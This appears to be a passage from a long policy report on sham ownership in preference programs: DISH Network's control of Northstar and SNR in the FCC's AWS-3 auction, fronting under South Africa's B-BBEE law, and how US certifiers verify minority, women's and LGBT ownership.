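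A 25 percent credit can decide an auction. Suppose two bidders each value a license at $75 million. The one without the credit has to stop at $75 million, while the one with it can bid up to $100 million, because it would pay only three quarters of its bid.

Bidders declared their status before the auction on a short form, stating their attributable revenue under penalty of perjury. The FCC checked the claim only after the bidding was over, when winners filed a long form with copies of every agreement that affected their status, such as shareholder, credit and management agreements. The FCC therefore did not have to study the papers of bidders who won nothing. Applicants bore some of the risk, since a winner had to pay the full amount of its bid if the FCC refused the credit. But if the FCC found that a winner did not deserve its discount, a rival that had dropped out against it could not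 return to the auction.

### One investor behind two new bidders

Northstar Wireless was eight days old at the deadline for short-form applications, and SNR Wireless LicenseCo was 14 days old. Neither had officers, directors or any real revenue. Their shared investor, the satellite television company DISH Network, had revenue of about $13 billion a year, more than 800 times the limit for the larger discount. According to *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Pillard, 2017), the first of two appeals court opinions on the case, DISH acquired 85 percent of each company through subsidiaries and became the operations manager of both. The three companies also signed agreements that let them coordinate their bids.

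The two companies won 43.5 percent of the licenses in the auction. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, filed when Northstar took the case to the Supreme Court, gives the amounts.

| | SNR | Northstar | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses won | 357 | 345 | 702 |
| Winning bids | $5,482,364,300 | $7,845,059,400 | $13,327,423,700 |
| Discount claimed (25%) | $1,370,591,075 | $1,961,264,850 | $3,331,855,925 |

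The Phoenix Center, a policy institute, reported that credits in the auction totaled $3.6 billion, which implies that all the other bidders together claimed only about $0.3 billion.

Eight parties asked the FCC to refuse the discounts. They included losing bidders, as well as nonprofit groups that supported help for small firms but thought DISH was abusing it. The FCC dismissed six of the petitions because the petitioners had not taken part in the auction. It considered the other two, and in August 2015 it ruled that DISH had de facto control of both companies, which meant that DISH's revenue was added to theirs and neither came close to qualifying.

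### The six-factor control test

The FCC decides case by case who has de facto control of a firm. Its main test, from a 1963 notice called *Intermountain Microwave*, considers who runs the firm's daily operations, who hires and fires its staff, whether it has free use of its facilities, who pays its expenses, who receives its profits, and who makes its policy. Northstar's and SNR's contracts had general terms that addressed these factors and seemed to promise independence, but more specific terms took most of it away.

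The contracts formally gave the small companies control of their daily operations. But under a management agreement, DISH handled engineering, signal tower construction, marketing, record keeping and contract negotiations, and the companies paid royalties to operate under its trademark. They had to consult DISH on every important part of their business plans, and DISH almost completely controlled their owners' compensation. To replace DISH as manager, they had to either prove in arbitration that it had committed a material breach, or give 12 months' notice and repay billions of dollars in loans at a higher interest rate.

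The management agreement also gave each company "authority and ultimate control" over hiring, supervising and dismissing staff. But each company's annual budget was too small to hire enough people to oversee the business, so it relied mainly on DISH's staff. Neither company could pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission, which gave DISH a veto over the hiring of any top executive. DISH also picked the systems manager, each company's point of contact with DISH, and the company could object only if the choice was not "reasonably acceptable."

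Their agreements gave the companies "unfettered use" of their facilities and equipment, but they had not built any yet, and another clause barred them from offering a service incompatible with DISH's. Since DISH had not chosen a technology for its own network, they could not safely start building theirs. This was the weakest of the FCC's six findings. Small carriers usually match their investor's technology so that the same devices work on both networks, and the FCC itself had encouraged this. Pillard called the agency's reasoning on this point "relatively thin" but deferred to it.

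As for expenses, the companies could borrow only up to $25 million from lenders other than DISH. That was less than half a percent of what either had bid, and they still had to pay for a national network. DISH had provided about 98 percent of the money for the winning bids and had agreed to fund all future construction and working capital.

The contracts divided profits in proportion to ownership, a normal arrangement that would have given the other owners 15 percent. But the companies had to build networks that earned money, then repay their loans from DISH, before anyone could take a profit. The FCC concluded that only DISH was likely to benefit.

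On policy, the companies described DISH as a purely passive investor. The FCC found that DISH made the essential decisions, including which wireless technology to use, how many licenses to hold, when to build, whether to own real estate and when to sell the business. It also found evidence of this in the bidding. In round 238, SNR withdrew a bid that had been leading for one license since round 77, which made it liable for an $11 million withdrawal payment. In the next round, Northstar took the lead for the same license at a price $11 million lower. With the discount, both amounts would have been about $8 million. SNR's other owners lost money and Northstar's gained, while DISH neither gained nor lost because it held the same stake in each company.

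The FCC objected separately to an option that let the companies' owners sell their stakes to DISH. Five years after receiving its licenses, each company had one 30-day window to require DISH to buy out its owners for the money they had invested plus an agreed annual return. If a company let the window close, its loans would fall due within two years. It could not borrow enough elsewhere to build a network in time, and DISH could block a sale to anyone else for ten years. Five years was also the earliest that a designated entity could sell to a large company without repaying any of its discount. Although the option was formally the companies' right, the FCC concluded that they would have little choice but to use it.

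### Full disclosure, full price

Keith Hedman and Dawn Hamilton hid who ran their company, but Northstar and SNR disclosed DISH's investment before the auction and filed the contracts afterwards. Some challengers still claimed that the companies had withheld important information and should lose their licenses. The FCC disagreed. Its finding that DISH controlled the companies was a legal conclusion drawn from facts they had disclosed, and it did not mean that they had breached their duty of candor to the agency. No bidder had shown that the companies' conduct had harmed it or broken antitrust law, either. The FCC therefore let them keep the licenses at full price.

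The companies paid for some of the licenses and defaulted on the rest. According to the FCC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), their liability for the abandoned licenses could reach $3,437,034,600, the full amount of their bids, plus 15 percent. The abandoned bids were slightly larger than the lost discount. The companies paid about $9.9 billion for the licenses they kept, when they had expected to pay about $10 billion for all 702. In October 2015, DISH also paid the FCC $515,555,190 on their behalf as an interim payment for the defaults.

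Commissioner Mignon Clyburn agreed that DISH had the power to control the companies, but she regretted that they would probably lose their licenses. She thought they had plainly lacked bargaining power with DISH, according to Next TV's *FCC Releases Text of Dish DE Decision*. If she was right, the small partners were not equal participants in a scheme. But a firm too weak to refuse its investor's terms is also unlikely to run its business against the investor's wishes, and the test was meant to check whether it could.

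### Contracts copied from earlier approvals

Northstar replied that the FCC had changed the rules after the auction. The company said its structure was "consistent with scores of other DEs approved by the FCC," according to RCR Wireless' *Northstar disputes FCC decision to revoke bidding credits*. In court, the companies relied on two of these designated entities, Denali Spectrum and Salmon PCS. In each case, a larger carrier owned 85 percent of the small firm and managed it. The FCC's Wireless Bureau, the staff office that handles such applications, approved each discount with the single word "granted." DISH had combined clauses from both sets of contracts in its own.

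Denali's investor did have powers similar to DISH's. It could veto large expenditures, departures of more than 10 percent from the annual budget, and any salary above $200,000. It could also stop Denali from borrowing more than $5 million from other lenders, a tighter limit than DISH imposed.

The court rejected the argument in 2017. Staff approvals issued without reasons did not bind the commissioners, who may never have seen the contracts. The earlier contracts also put less pressure on the small firm to sell than DISH's did. Denali had to build a service in only one area, around Chicago, and had ten years before its first loan payment and 14 to repay the loan in full. Its investor could buy it but did not have to. Salmon's investor had to follow a construction timetable, and if it fell behind, Salmon could hire someone else at the investor's expense. Salmon's controlling owner also had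 three chances to sell, compared with one under DISH's contracts. Nobody had cited an earlier case in which two supposedly separate small firms coordinated their bids so that one gained at the other's expense.

The court's distinctions are persuasive on the option to sell, but they don't excuse the Wireless Bureau. An applicant who read the bureau's past approvals would reasonably have concluded that an investor could own 85 percent of a small firm, manage it and veto its larger decisions. The bureau had never explained where the limit was, so firms could see which clauses it had approved but not why.

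The Phoenix Center, which filed a brief supporting the companies, pointed out that the rules at the time did not prohibit their financial relationship with DISH. A blog post, Wetmachine's *So What's This "Designated Entity" Thing*, argued that by every measure the FCC had traditionally used, Auction 97 was its most successful in awarding licenses to small and minority-owned firms. That is a fair criticism of the measures, which counted licenses by the status of the winning bidder. If DISH controlled two of the bidders, 702 licenses under its control were counted as a success for small business.

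### Fair notice and the right to cure

An agency may not penalize a firm under a rule unless the firm had fair notice of it, meaning the firm could work out with reasonable certainty what the agency expected. The court held that Northstar and SNR had fair notice of the control test. Guidance from 1994 had described an arrangement almost identical to theirs, which combined generous loans with a single chance to sell.

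However, the companies did not have fair notice that the FCC would refuse them a chance to change their contracts to remove DISH's control. In *ClearComm*, a 2001 case, the Wireless Bureau had negotiated such changes for a firm whose investor had too much power, and the full commission later endorsed the decision. The court therefore sent the case back so that the companies could renegotiate with DISH.

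The FCC had warned that bidders would have little reason to comply in the first place if they could bargain over their contracts after losing a discount. An investor could begin with as much control as it liked and give up only what the agency noticed. Pillard answered that the FCC could refuse to let applicants cure their contracts in the future, provided it told them clearly in advance.

Northstar and SNR filed new contracts in June 2018 that ended the management agreements and converted most of the debt into preferred equity, a kind of share that entitled DISH to regular dividends. Each company still owed DISH $500 million in loans. The contracts also extended the window for selling to DISH from 30 days to 90 and added a second window a year later. But any missed dividend would increase DISH's stake, and DISH could still stop the companies from borrowing significant sums elsewhere. DISH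 also gained a veto over leases of major assets, including the licenses. Leasing spectrum to another carrier is one of the few ways a company without a network can raise money, so this veto made the companies more dependent on DISH.

The FCC refused the discounts again in 2020. The companies complained that its staff had not negotiated with them, and that they still lacked fair notice. The court ruled against them on both points in June 2022. Millett (2022) explained in *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* that the FCC had given them a chance to cure, as the 2017 ruling required. By then they had the FCC's detailed findings and a court opinion reviewing those findings point by point. They had removed the management agreement, the most visible sign of DISH's control, but kept most of the financial terms that made them dependent on DISH.

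SNR's owners used their option to sell to DISH in November 2021, and Northstar's did the same in late 2022. The FCC had predicted both sales. But by then the companies had lost $3.3 billion in expected savings and a large share of their licenses, so the sales do not prove that the owners would have sold if the companies had received the discounts.

### Rule changes since 1994

The FCC's 1994 guidance made outside investment easier by saying that a passive investor could generally have a say in major decisions, such as taking on significant debt or selling major assets, without taking control. It also tightened the test by warning that several such rights together might amount to control, and that the FCC would treat a firm as controlled from the time of the auction if the terms of its agreements were designed to force it into a sale.

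Even a small firm with an unobjectionable ownership structure could win a license at a discount and then let a large carrier use it, much as a pass-through company hands its contract to another firm. In 2006 the FCC tightened its rules to restrict how much spectrum designated entities, the firms eligible for discounts, could lease or resell to others. A federal appeals court struck down part of the 2006 rules in 2010, but it left in place a rule that if a small firm leased or resold more than a fixed share of its spectrum to another company, the FCC counted that company's revenue as the small firm's own.

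The FCC replaced that limit in July 2015, a month before it ruled on Northstar and SNR, but the new rules did not apply to Auction 97. Some of the main changes loosened the rules and others tightened them.

| Change in 2015 | Effect |
|---|---|
| Two-part control test replaces the bright-line limit on leasing and resale | Looser |
| New credit for rural service providers | Looser |
| Cap on the total credit a bidder can receive in one auction | Tighter |
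| Limit on how much of a license's spectrum the small firm's own investors may use | Tighter |
| Ban on most joint bidding agreements | Tighter |
| Ban on separate applications by companies under common control, with a narrow rural exception | Tighter |

Under the two-part test, the FCC examines who controls the firm and then, license by license, who controls the spectrum. A small firm can therefore lease out more of its spectrum than the bright line allowed, if it keeps control. The FCC explained in *Updating Part 1 Competitive Bidding Rules* (2015) that the four largest carriers by then served more than 98 percent of mobile subscribers. Even well-funded corporations had failed to break into the market, so it was unrealistic to expect small firms to build networks straight away. Income from leasing might give them a start. The credits had helped small firms grow before. MetroPCS and Cricket,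 the carrier that later owned 85 percent of Denali, both began as designated entities. MetroPCS had 9 million customers when T-Mobile bought it, and Cricket's parent company had more than 4.5 million when AT&T bought it in 2014.

The two-part test changed the aim of the discounts as well as the criterion for receiving them. The 1994 guidance favored firms that meant to build and run their own networks. By 2015 the FCC was willing to help a firm that started by leasing its spectrum to others, hoping it would later become a carrier. Some arrangements that would once have looked like nominal compliance therefore became acceptable.

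Unlike a control test, the cap limits how much the FCC can lose if it misjudges who controls a bidder, so a large company has less to gain from setting up a small one. But the cap also applies to a genuine small firm that raises enough money to bid for many licenses. The two bans target conduct that was lawful in Auction 97. SNR, Northstar and DISH could not sign the same bidding agreement today, and if DISH controlled both small companies, they could not file separately.

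### The 2026 resale

The FCC resold the abandoned spectrum in June 2026. Shortly before bidding began, the agency settled with EchoStar, which had acquired DISH in 2024. EchoStar agreed to cover any shortfall between the original bids and the new ones, less the $515.6 million that DISH had already paid, so it would owe nothing more if the spectrum sold for at least $2,921,479,410. After the auction, the FCC (2026) confirmed by letter that EchoStar owed nothing more. The agency kept the earlier payment, which is less than a sixth of the discount the companies had sought. Under the settlement, the government can still bring claims under the False Claims Act, the law that whistleblowers used against Broadway and Cornerstone.

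Most of the spectrum on sale was available because Northstar and SNR had defaulted. The FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026) reports that seven bidders won 200 licenses. Their winning bids came to $3,572,889,200 before credits and $3,572,347,950 after them:

$3,572,889,200 − $3,572,347,950 = $541,250.

Discounts therefore reduced the total by about $0.54 million, or 0.015 percent, compared with the $3.6 billion that bidders claimed in Auction 97. The $0.54 million includes credits for rural providers, and the FCC had not yet checked the winners' eligibility when it published the figures.

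The comparison does not show that the 2015 rules caused the fall in credits. Two bidders with one investor, DISH, accounted for more than nine tenths of the credits in Auction 97, so most of the fall happened because nobody repeated what DISH had done. The rules may have discouraged another attempt, but so may the FCC's decision, under the older rules, to refuse the discounts, and the half-billion dollars that DISH paid after the defaults.

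The auctions also differed in size. Auction 97 had 1,614 licenses and 70 qualified bidders, while the 2026 auction had only 17 qualified bidders. The mobile market had also become more concentrated, with three national carriers instead of the four in 2015. Genuine small firms may have had less reason to bid in 2026, regardless of the discount rules. The total would look the same whether sham bidders had stayed away or honest small firms had given up.

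## Black ownership scores in South Africa

South Africa's Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment (B-BBEE) policy aims to change who owns and manages an economy that was largely reserved for whites under apartheid. Unlike the SBA and the FCC, which decide whether a small firm qualifies for a benefit, it scores companies of every size on what they do for black people, and black ownership is one part of the score. The law counts African, Coloured and Indian citizens as black, but generally excludes people who became citizens after apartheid ended in April 1994.

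Business Day's *Low broad-based BEE reporting a concern to commission* (2026) lists the scorecard's five elements: ownership, management control, skills development, enterprise and supplier development, and socio-economic development (community spending). For larger companies, a rating agency checks the evidence, adds up the points and issues a certificate showing a level, with Level 1 the best. Parliament of South Africa's *Broad-Based Black Economic Empowerment Act, 2003* (2003) requires state bodies to apply the scheme's codes of good practice when they set criteria for licenses, purchases, grants and the sale of state companies. Private customers also care about a supplier's status, because buying from black-owned firms earns them points on their own scorecards.

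Suppose a pump company needs 60 points to reach the level its largest customer demands. The figures below are invented, except for the 25 points for ownership.

| Element | Points available | Before share deal | After share deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| Management control | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Skills development | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Suppliers | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Community spending | 5 | 5 | 5 |
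| Total | 100 | 50 | 70 |

The company gains 20 points by transferring shares to black investors, without promoting or training anyone. To gain as much from management and skills, it would need a perfect score on both. Lawyers can complete a share deal in weeks, while developing senior managers may take years.

### Three forms of fronting

Window-dressing, one of three forms of fronting in the trade department's guidelines, means giving black people titles or shares but keeping them out of the business. ENSafrica's *B-BBEE Window Dressing* (2026) describes a Mr. Johannes, who held 26 percent of Waterzone, a supplier to mines, for 14 years. A High Court found that the company had brought him in solely to meet B-BBEE requirements. In August 2024, Waterzone told him to make way for a black woman, who would improve its score. He refused, and the court later ordered Waterzone to give him its records.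 The court also criticized Johannes for going along with the scheme and neglecting his duties as a director.

In benefit diversion, black shareholders don't receive the money their stake should bring. A 30 percent shareholder gets very little if the company first pays most of its profits to a white-owned sister firm as fees. In SAnews' *Fronting contributes to slow economic transformation* (2016), a deputy trade minister described share deals that passed no economic value to black people while the companies kept winning government contracts.

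An opportunistic intermediary has a good B-BBEE status and lets another business use it, much like a pass-through. According to Bizcommunity, Zodwa Ntuli, who then headed the commission that investigates fronting, was concerned that companies were creating new 51 percent black-owned entities to trade through. Warning signs include restrictions on whom the intermediary may buy from or sell to, and too few resources to stay in business.

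### Viking Pony and the duty to investigate

The leading case began when Hidro-Tech Systems, which installed equipment at water and sewage works, kept losing Cape Town contracts to Viking Pony Africa Pumps despite bidding lower prices. Procurement rules then gave bidders extra points for shares held by "historically disadvantaged individuals". Viking claimed that such individuals held 70 percent of its shares, while Hidro-Tech claimed 30 percent.

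In 2008 Hidro-Tech gave the city evidence from two men who had left Viking's group to work for it. Supreme Court of Appeal's *Viking Pony Africa Pumps v Hidro-Tech Systems* (2010) sets out their claims. Johannes James, a black director who had owned 35 percent of Viking, earned 5,600 rand a month, while Heinie Zandberg, a white employee, earned 23,500 rand. James said that he had never seen the accounts or taken part in a meaningful decision. He received 47,000 rand in dividends over three years, and 23,000 rand for his shares when he left. Viking's annual net profit was about 1.5 million rand, so his share of one year's profit would have been:

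0.35 × 1,500,000 = 525,000 rand.

A company may reinvest its profits, so the small dividends are weak evidence of fronting. The sale of a stake with a claim to 525,000 rand of annual profit for only 23,000 rand is harder to explain. Hidro-Tech alleged that the benefits of Viking's contracts went to Bunker Hill Pumps, a white-owned sister company at the same premises. Hidro-Tech's complaint therefore covered all three forms of fronting.

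The procurement rules already barred bidders from claiming points for shareholders who did not help manage and control the firm in proportion to their stakes. But the city did little to find out whether Viking's shareholders met this requirement. It sent the complaint to the contractor that ran its supplier database, which did not investigate beyond a company's stated shareholding. The city's head of tenders wrote in an email that its legal staff had advised him not to "involve the City".

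Procurement rules required a public body to act "upon detecting" that a bidder had obtained points by fraud. In *Viking Pony Africa Pumps (Pty) Ltd t/a Tricom Africa v Hidro-Tech Systems* (2010), Viking argued that the city could not detect a fraud until someone had established it as fact. The Constitutional Court unanimously disagreed and held that a public body must investigate plausible allegations. According to the judgment, as quoted on the legal blog Constitutionally Speaking, a reasonable suspicion is enough, and the strength of the information determines what action is appropriate. The blog's author doubted that municipalities would investigate companies with ties to the ruling party as readily as other companies.

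The case settled what duty the city had to Hidro-Tech, but not whether Viking was a front. A High Court judge had concluded that Viking's black shareholders were not actively involved in management, but both sides agreed on appeal that he should not have weighed that evidence.

### A crime defined by its effect

Until 2013, the law dealt with fronting through the ordinary crime of fraud, as Holmes (2015) explained in *BEE Update*. Fraud is a poor fit for a company whose black shareholders are real and whose share register is accurate. In a 2013 amendment, Parliament made fronting a separate crime and defined it by its effect, as any arrangement that "directly or indirectly undermines or frustrates" the aims of the B-BBEE Act. The definition lists examples that correspond to the three forms in the guidelines.

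A company can therefore disclose every contract and still be fronting. The FCC did not treat the terms Northstar and SNR disclosed as misconduct, but a South African company that disclosed similar terms with a black shareholder might be prosecuted. The offender must have acted knowingly, but the Act includes people who reasonably ought to have known or investigated, so an executive cannot avoid liability just by not asking questions.

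| Penalty | Who faces it | Requires a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years in prison, a fine, or both | Individuals who engage in fronting | Yes |
| Fine of up to 10 percent of annual turnover | Companies that engage in fronting | Yes |
| 10-year ban on business with the state | Convicted individuals and companies | Yes |
| Up to 12 months in prison, a fine, or both | Verifiers and officials who know of fronting and fail to report it | Yes |
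| Cancellation of a contract or license | Companies that knowingly gave false information about their status | No |

For a company with Viking's estimated turnover of 35 million rand, the maximum fine would be 3.5 million rand. The court can limit the ban to the directors or shareholders responsible, which protects the company's other owners but might also let the company keep doing business with the state under new management.

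The amendment also created the B-BBEE Commission, which opened in 2016. It can investigate complaints, summon witnesses, make findings and ask a court to stop a fronting practice. It cannot impose fines, and it must refer suspected crimes to prosecutors or the police.

Many small firms certify themselves instead of going through verification. The owner swears an affidavit stating the firm's turnover and the percentage owned by black people, and the codes assign a level on that basis. This spares a plumber with two employees from paying an agency to assess management and training programs the business doesn't have. Lying in the affidavit is a crime, but even a truthful affidavit can conceal a front. Because no verifier examines the firm, verifiers' duty to report fronting doesn't help catch it.

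Verification also has weaknesses. IT-Online's *Fronting places pressure on B-BBEE success* (2020) reports that some companies bought certificates from unscrupulous agencies. In SABC News' *BBBEE report shows an improvement in transformation compliance*, Tshediso Matona, the current commissioner, acknowledged that some certificates "don't reflect the reality".

### Sixty cases waiting for prosecutors

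By October 2020 the commission had received 822 complaints, 687 of them about fronting. It had finalized 386 cases, referred 22 to the companies regulator, and referred seven to prosecutors and the police. In March 2026 Matona said that 60 fronting cases referred for prosecution were "just sitting there", according to The Mercury (2026). These figures don't include any convictions, so they aren't evidence that a court has ever imposed the Act's penalties. They also don't show how common fronting is, because they depend on who complains.

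The delay also keeps findings from the public, because once the commission has referred a case, it cannot publish its finding until prosecutors bring charges. If they never do, other public buyers may keep accepting the company's certificate without knowing that the commission considers the company a front.

The commission has had trouble completing its investigations. In the Sunday Times article *BEE fronters ‘evade justice’ as watchdog lacks bite* (2026), it acknowledged that it had only two dedicated investigators in the 2024/25 financial year. It said it had since increased the number to nine and borrowed six officials from the trade department, but it would not disclose its caseload. Regulations require it to make a finding within one year of receiving a complaint. In 2023/24 the High Court set aside about five findings because of this limit, and the commission said the rulings affected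 roughly 90 percent of its ongoing investigations. Kganki Matabane, chief executive of the Black Business Council, said his organization had referred many cases with little success.

In November 2026, the government proposed extending the limit to two and a half years. Fasken's *Draft Amended B-BBEE Regulations Propose Reporting Relief For Public Bodies* (2026) notes that businesses could then spend much longer under investigation. More time would make findings harder to overturn, but it would not get the 60 referred cases to court. The draft regulations would also let public bodies report on their own B-BBEE compliance without verified information.

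### Shares that workers own through a trust

Many companies earn ownership points through a trust that holds shares for a group of employees or a community. This lets workers who could never afford to buy shares benefit from them, and facilitating ownership by workers is one of the Act's stated aims. But the trustees vote the shares, so whoever appoints the trustees controls those votes. The deputy minister quoted by SAnews complained that company executives were often trustees and influenced everything the trusts did.

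Foskor, a phosphate miner controlled by the state's Industrial Development Corporation, set up such a trust in 2010. The trust acquired 6 percent of the company for 1,800 employees. The stake was then worth 210 million rand, or about 117,000 rand per worker before subtracting the debt that financed the purchase. The agreement promised the workers shares in March 2018 if Foskor had listed on the stock exchange, and cash if it had not. According to Sunday Times' *Foskor accused of ‘fronting’ in worker share deal* (2026), they received neither. The commission found that the workers had no part in electing the trustees, that Foskor controlled the trust's decisions, and that the trust had helped the company gain access to a mining license. Foskor chose not to respond to the findings.

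An employee representative complained in 2019, so the finding came long after the commission's one-year deadline. Unless the commission validly extended that deadline, Foskor may be able to have the finding set aside without defending the trust.

The law firm Werksmans disagrees with the commission about how much power black shareholders must have. It argues that the codes allow black people to hold shares indirectly and passively, with no role in management. The commission appears to treat the lack of a right to appoint a director as a sign of possible fronting. The firm says this arguably adds a requirement that only the minister can impose. Its argument is strongest for a trust that pays its beneficiaries properly, since they receive real wealth even if they make no decisions. It is a weak defence of Foskor, whose workers received neither a vote nor the promised payout.

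A passive majority owner clearly defeats the purpose of the American program for disabled veterans. But B-BBEE is meant to redistribute both wealth and control, and a trust may redistribute wealth without redistributing control. The Waterzone court thought that black partners should gain business knowledge and experience as well as money. If the court is right, a scorecard that gives full ownership points for passive shares rewards nominal compliance by design.

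The commission's data give this view some support. It analyzed 28,131 certificates from 2013 to 2023, and Polity's *Report reveals measurable, but uneven progress on South Africa's transformation goals* (2026) summarizes the results. The average ownership score rose from 12.4 points to 21.4, or about 86 percent of the 25 available. The management control score stalled after 2018 and reached only about 54 percent of its available points, with little change at board and top management level over the decade. Companies found it easier to earn points for black shareholders than for black managers. This could be because many share deals existed only on paper, or because the deals were real and senior jobs changed hands more slowly. The 86 percent is a share of points, and the share of many companies that black people own is far lower. In agriculture, for example, it was 19.9 percent.

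Better enforcement would help people such as James, whose alleged treatment broke existing rules. It would do less about passive shareholdings that the codes permit, unless courts accept the commission's stricter reading of the Act. The government has announced a review of the legislation, and in January 2026 it published draft changes to the codes. Companies would have new targets for buying from black-owned suppliers, including 25 percent from wholly black-owned firms and 25 percent from firms that are 51 to 99 percent black-owned (Makhubele, 2026, *Minister Of Trade, Industry And Competition Issues Proposed Amendments*). These targets would make a high ownership percentage more valuable, and so more tempting to fake.

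The draft would also offer up to 20 points to companies that pay 3 percent of their after-tax profit into a fund for black-owned businesses instead of developing suppliers themselves. A verifier can confirm such a payment from bank records, which is much easier than finding out whether a shareholder has any say in the business. Whether the money reaches genuine black-owned firms would depend on how well the fund checks its applicants.

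## Certifying minority, LGBT and Indigenous ownership

Alongside these public programs, many large American companies set their own goals for buying from minority suppliers, though no law requires them to, and rely on outside certifiers to determine which firms qualify. The oldest of the three main certifiers, the National Minority Supplier Development Council (NMSDC), dates from 1972. Its network has 1,700 corporate members and more than 12,000 certified firms, according to Union Pacific's *How to Guide to a Corporate Minority Business Development Program*, which also sets out the council's definitions. The other two are the Women's Business Enterprise National Council (WBENC), which certifies women's firms, and the National LGBT Chamber of Commerce (NGLCC), which certifies firms with lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender owners.

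The Department of Veterans Affairs could look up a disabled veteran in its own database. A private certifier has no such register of ethnicity or sexual orientation, so it has to decide what counts as proof.

### Proof of identity

WBENC has the easiest task. According to WBENC's *Certification FAQs*, a birth certificate or passport is enough to prove both gender and citizenship.

Ethnicity is harder to document. NMSDC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* requires an owner to be at least 25 percent Asian-Indian, Asian-Pacific, Black, Hispanic or Native American, and to supply documents that support the claim. One grandparent can be enough, so the owner may need records from two generations back. The owner must also be a U.S. citizen, which excludes permanent residents. The council's current web pages refer instead to a citizen who "identifies as" a member of one of the groups, but the council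 still asks for proof of ethnicity.

The Supplier Clearinghouse, which certifies suppliers for California's utilities, lets applicants document their ethnicity with a birth certificate, a parent's or grandparent's birth certificate, or three declarations from recognized minority community organizations (Peninsula Clean Energy, *SCH Application Document List*, 2024). The declarations help people whose family papers are lost or don't record ethnicity, but they also make the certifier depend on how well those organizations know the applicant.

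Native American applicants to the Clearinghouse need a tribal enrollment card, a letter from the tribal chairman or, if the reservation no longer exists, a letter from the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs. The tribe or the Bureau has already decided whether the applicant is Native American, and the certifier only has to confirm that decision. The drawback is that applicants of Native descent who are not enrolled in a tribe will fail, whatever their family history.

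Sexual orientation leaves the fewest records. NGLCC asks for an affidavit and then for other documents to support it. NGLCC's *LGBTQ Status Qualifiers for Business Owners* (2024) explains that its committee compares the documents to stop ineligible applicants from obtaining certification dishonestly, and that more documents make a stronger case. The 2023 edition lists personal documents such as surrogacy contracts and medical records, petitions for hospital visiting rights, letters from a physician or therapist confirming transgender status, and bills for gender affirmation surgery. It also lists the military discharge form, which in the past could record homosexuality as the reason for dismissal.

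Other items on the list are much easier to produce. *Can You Prove You're Gay?*, a critical report from the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, notes that NGLCC accepts letters from three personal references, a social media account, and videos or podcasts in which the owner states their status. An impostor could assemble all of this in an afternoon. The affidavit also doesn't need a notary or a witness.

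NGLCC could stop accepting letters and podcasts and insist on medical or legal records, but it would then lose many of the people it exists to certify. A bisexual woman married to a man may have no official document that mentions her orientation. A gay owner who has not told his family or customers may have deliberately left no record. The owners most exposed to discrimination could therefore have the least evidence, while a determined liar can still ask three friends to sign letters. Stricter proof also means that a business association collects its applicants' medical histories. The Detroit LGBT Chamber's *FAQ* says that NGLCC keeps files under lock and key and that committee members from a competing industry do not see them, but these safeguards don't help an applicant who would rather not hand over the records.

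The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 10.66 Ownership/Control by Members of Eligible Groups* requires applicants to the state's program for minority, female and disabled owners to submit official documents if they are available. If the documents are missing or insufficient, the state will consider other evidence. This is fairer to honest applicants who lack them, but two officials could reach different conclusions about the same file.

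How much strictness is justified depends on how often people lie about who they are. In most of the cases so far, they lied about other things, most often who ran the business. Dawn Hamilton did not need a false ancestry to act as Keith Hedman's figurehead, and the veteran with the restaurant in Pennsylvania really was disabled. A front works best with an owner whose identity will pass any check. More intrusive proof of identity would therefore not prevent the most common form of nominal compliance in those programs.

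### Ownership, control and the site visit

Private certifiers borrowed much of their approach to control from the government. WBENC (2018) adapted its standards from the federal rules for disadvantaged firms in transport projects. WBENC's *Certification Eligibility* requires women to own at least 51 percent of the business, have unrestricted control of it, and have made a proportionate investment of capital or expertise.

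WBENC (2026) asks for the names of everyone who can sign on the company's bank accounts, and for any restrictions, such as a rule that checks above $10,000 need two signatures. Such a rule could give a husband or investor a veto over every large payment. WBENC also requires proof of the woman's investment, but accepts a canceled check, a list of equipment or just a written statement from the owner. Even a check would not reveal a secret loan like the brother-in-law's in the transport rules.

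NMSDC's *Definition of an MBE* (a minority business enterprise) requires minority owners to hold 51 percent of each class of voting stock and 51 percent of all stock, measured by what they would receive if the company were liquidated. The buyers' guide adds that a stake does not count if a non-minority party holds an option on it that affects control or profits. A loan agreement that limits the owner's usual discretion is also a ground for refusal. DISH's loans to Northstar and SNR gave it a say in how they operated, so both companies would have struggled to meet that standard.

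According to NMSDC's *Certification Process*, after a firm submits its paperwork, a specialist arranges a site visit or virtual interview, contacts the applicant's references, and does further research where necessary. The council aims to finish within 45 business days and charges about $270 to $1,700, depending on the firm's revenue. The FAQ says that the owners of at least 51 percent must attend the visit, and that most doubts concern operational control. Reviewers check whether the minority owner can make daily and major decisions without a non-minority owner's cooperation or vote. NGLCC's *Certification Criteria & Process* describes a similar job for its visitor, who corroborates the application before a national committee reviews it.

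A virtual interview costs both sides less but lets the interviewer notice less. An interviewer who sees only the owner's desk on camera will miss another firm's name on the trucks outside. Renewal involves even less scrutiny. NMSDC certificates last one year, and an owner who reports no change in ownership, management or control submits very little paperwork.

The people who decide whether to certify a firm also have an interest in the outcome. According to the FAQ, corporate members staff the NMSDC certification committee and certified firms have no seats, which keeps a supplier from voting against its own competitor. But the corporate members are also the buyers and have purchasing goals to meet, so a purchasing manager who already relies on a supplier gains if the committee certifies it. Federal buyers with veteran targets were in the same position.

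### Voting control with a quarter of the equity

In 1999 the council considered certifying firms in which minority owners held well under half the equity. Reports of the proposed minimum varied. Most members of the 80-seat board expected a minimum close to 20 percent, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article summarized by IRE, an association of investigative journalists. *Plan to Ease Rules on Minority Designation Prompts Protests*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, put it at 25 percent, and a later article in the same paper put it at 30 percent.

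The argument for the change was that minority-owned suppliers needed more access to capital. Corporations were bundling small contracts into large ones, and suppliers that could not grow would lose the work. Private equity firms usually want a majority stake, but the 51 percent rule let minority owners sell at most 49 percent to non-minority investors. Owners could instead borrow, which was riskier, or look for investors from minority groups, who were few. NMSDC says that minorities owned less than 1 percent of private equity funds when its program began, and 2.4 percent when it later revised the rules.

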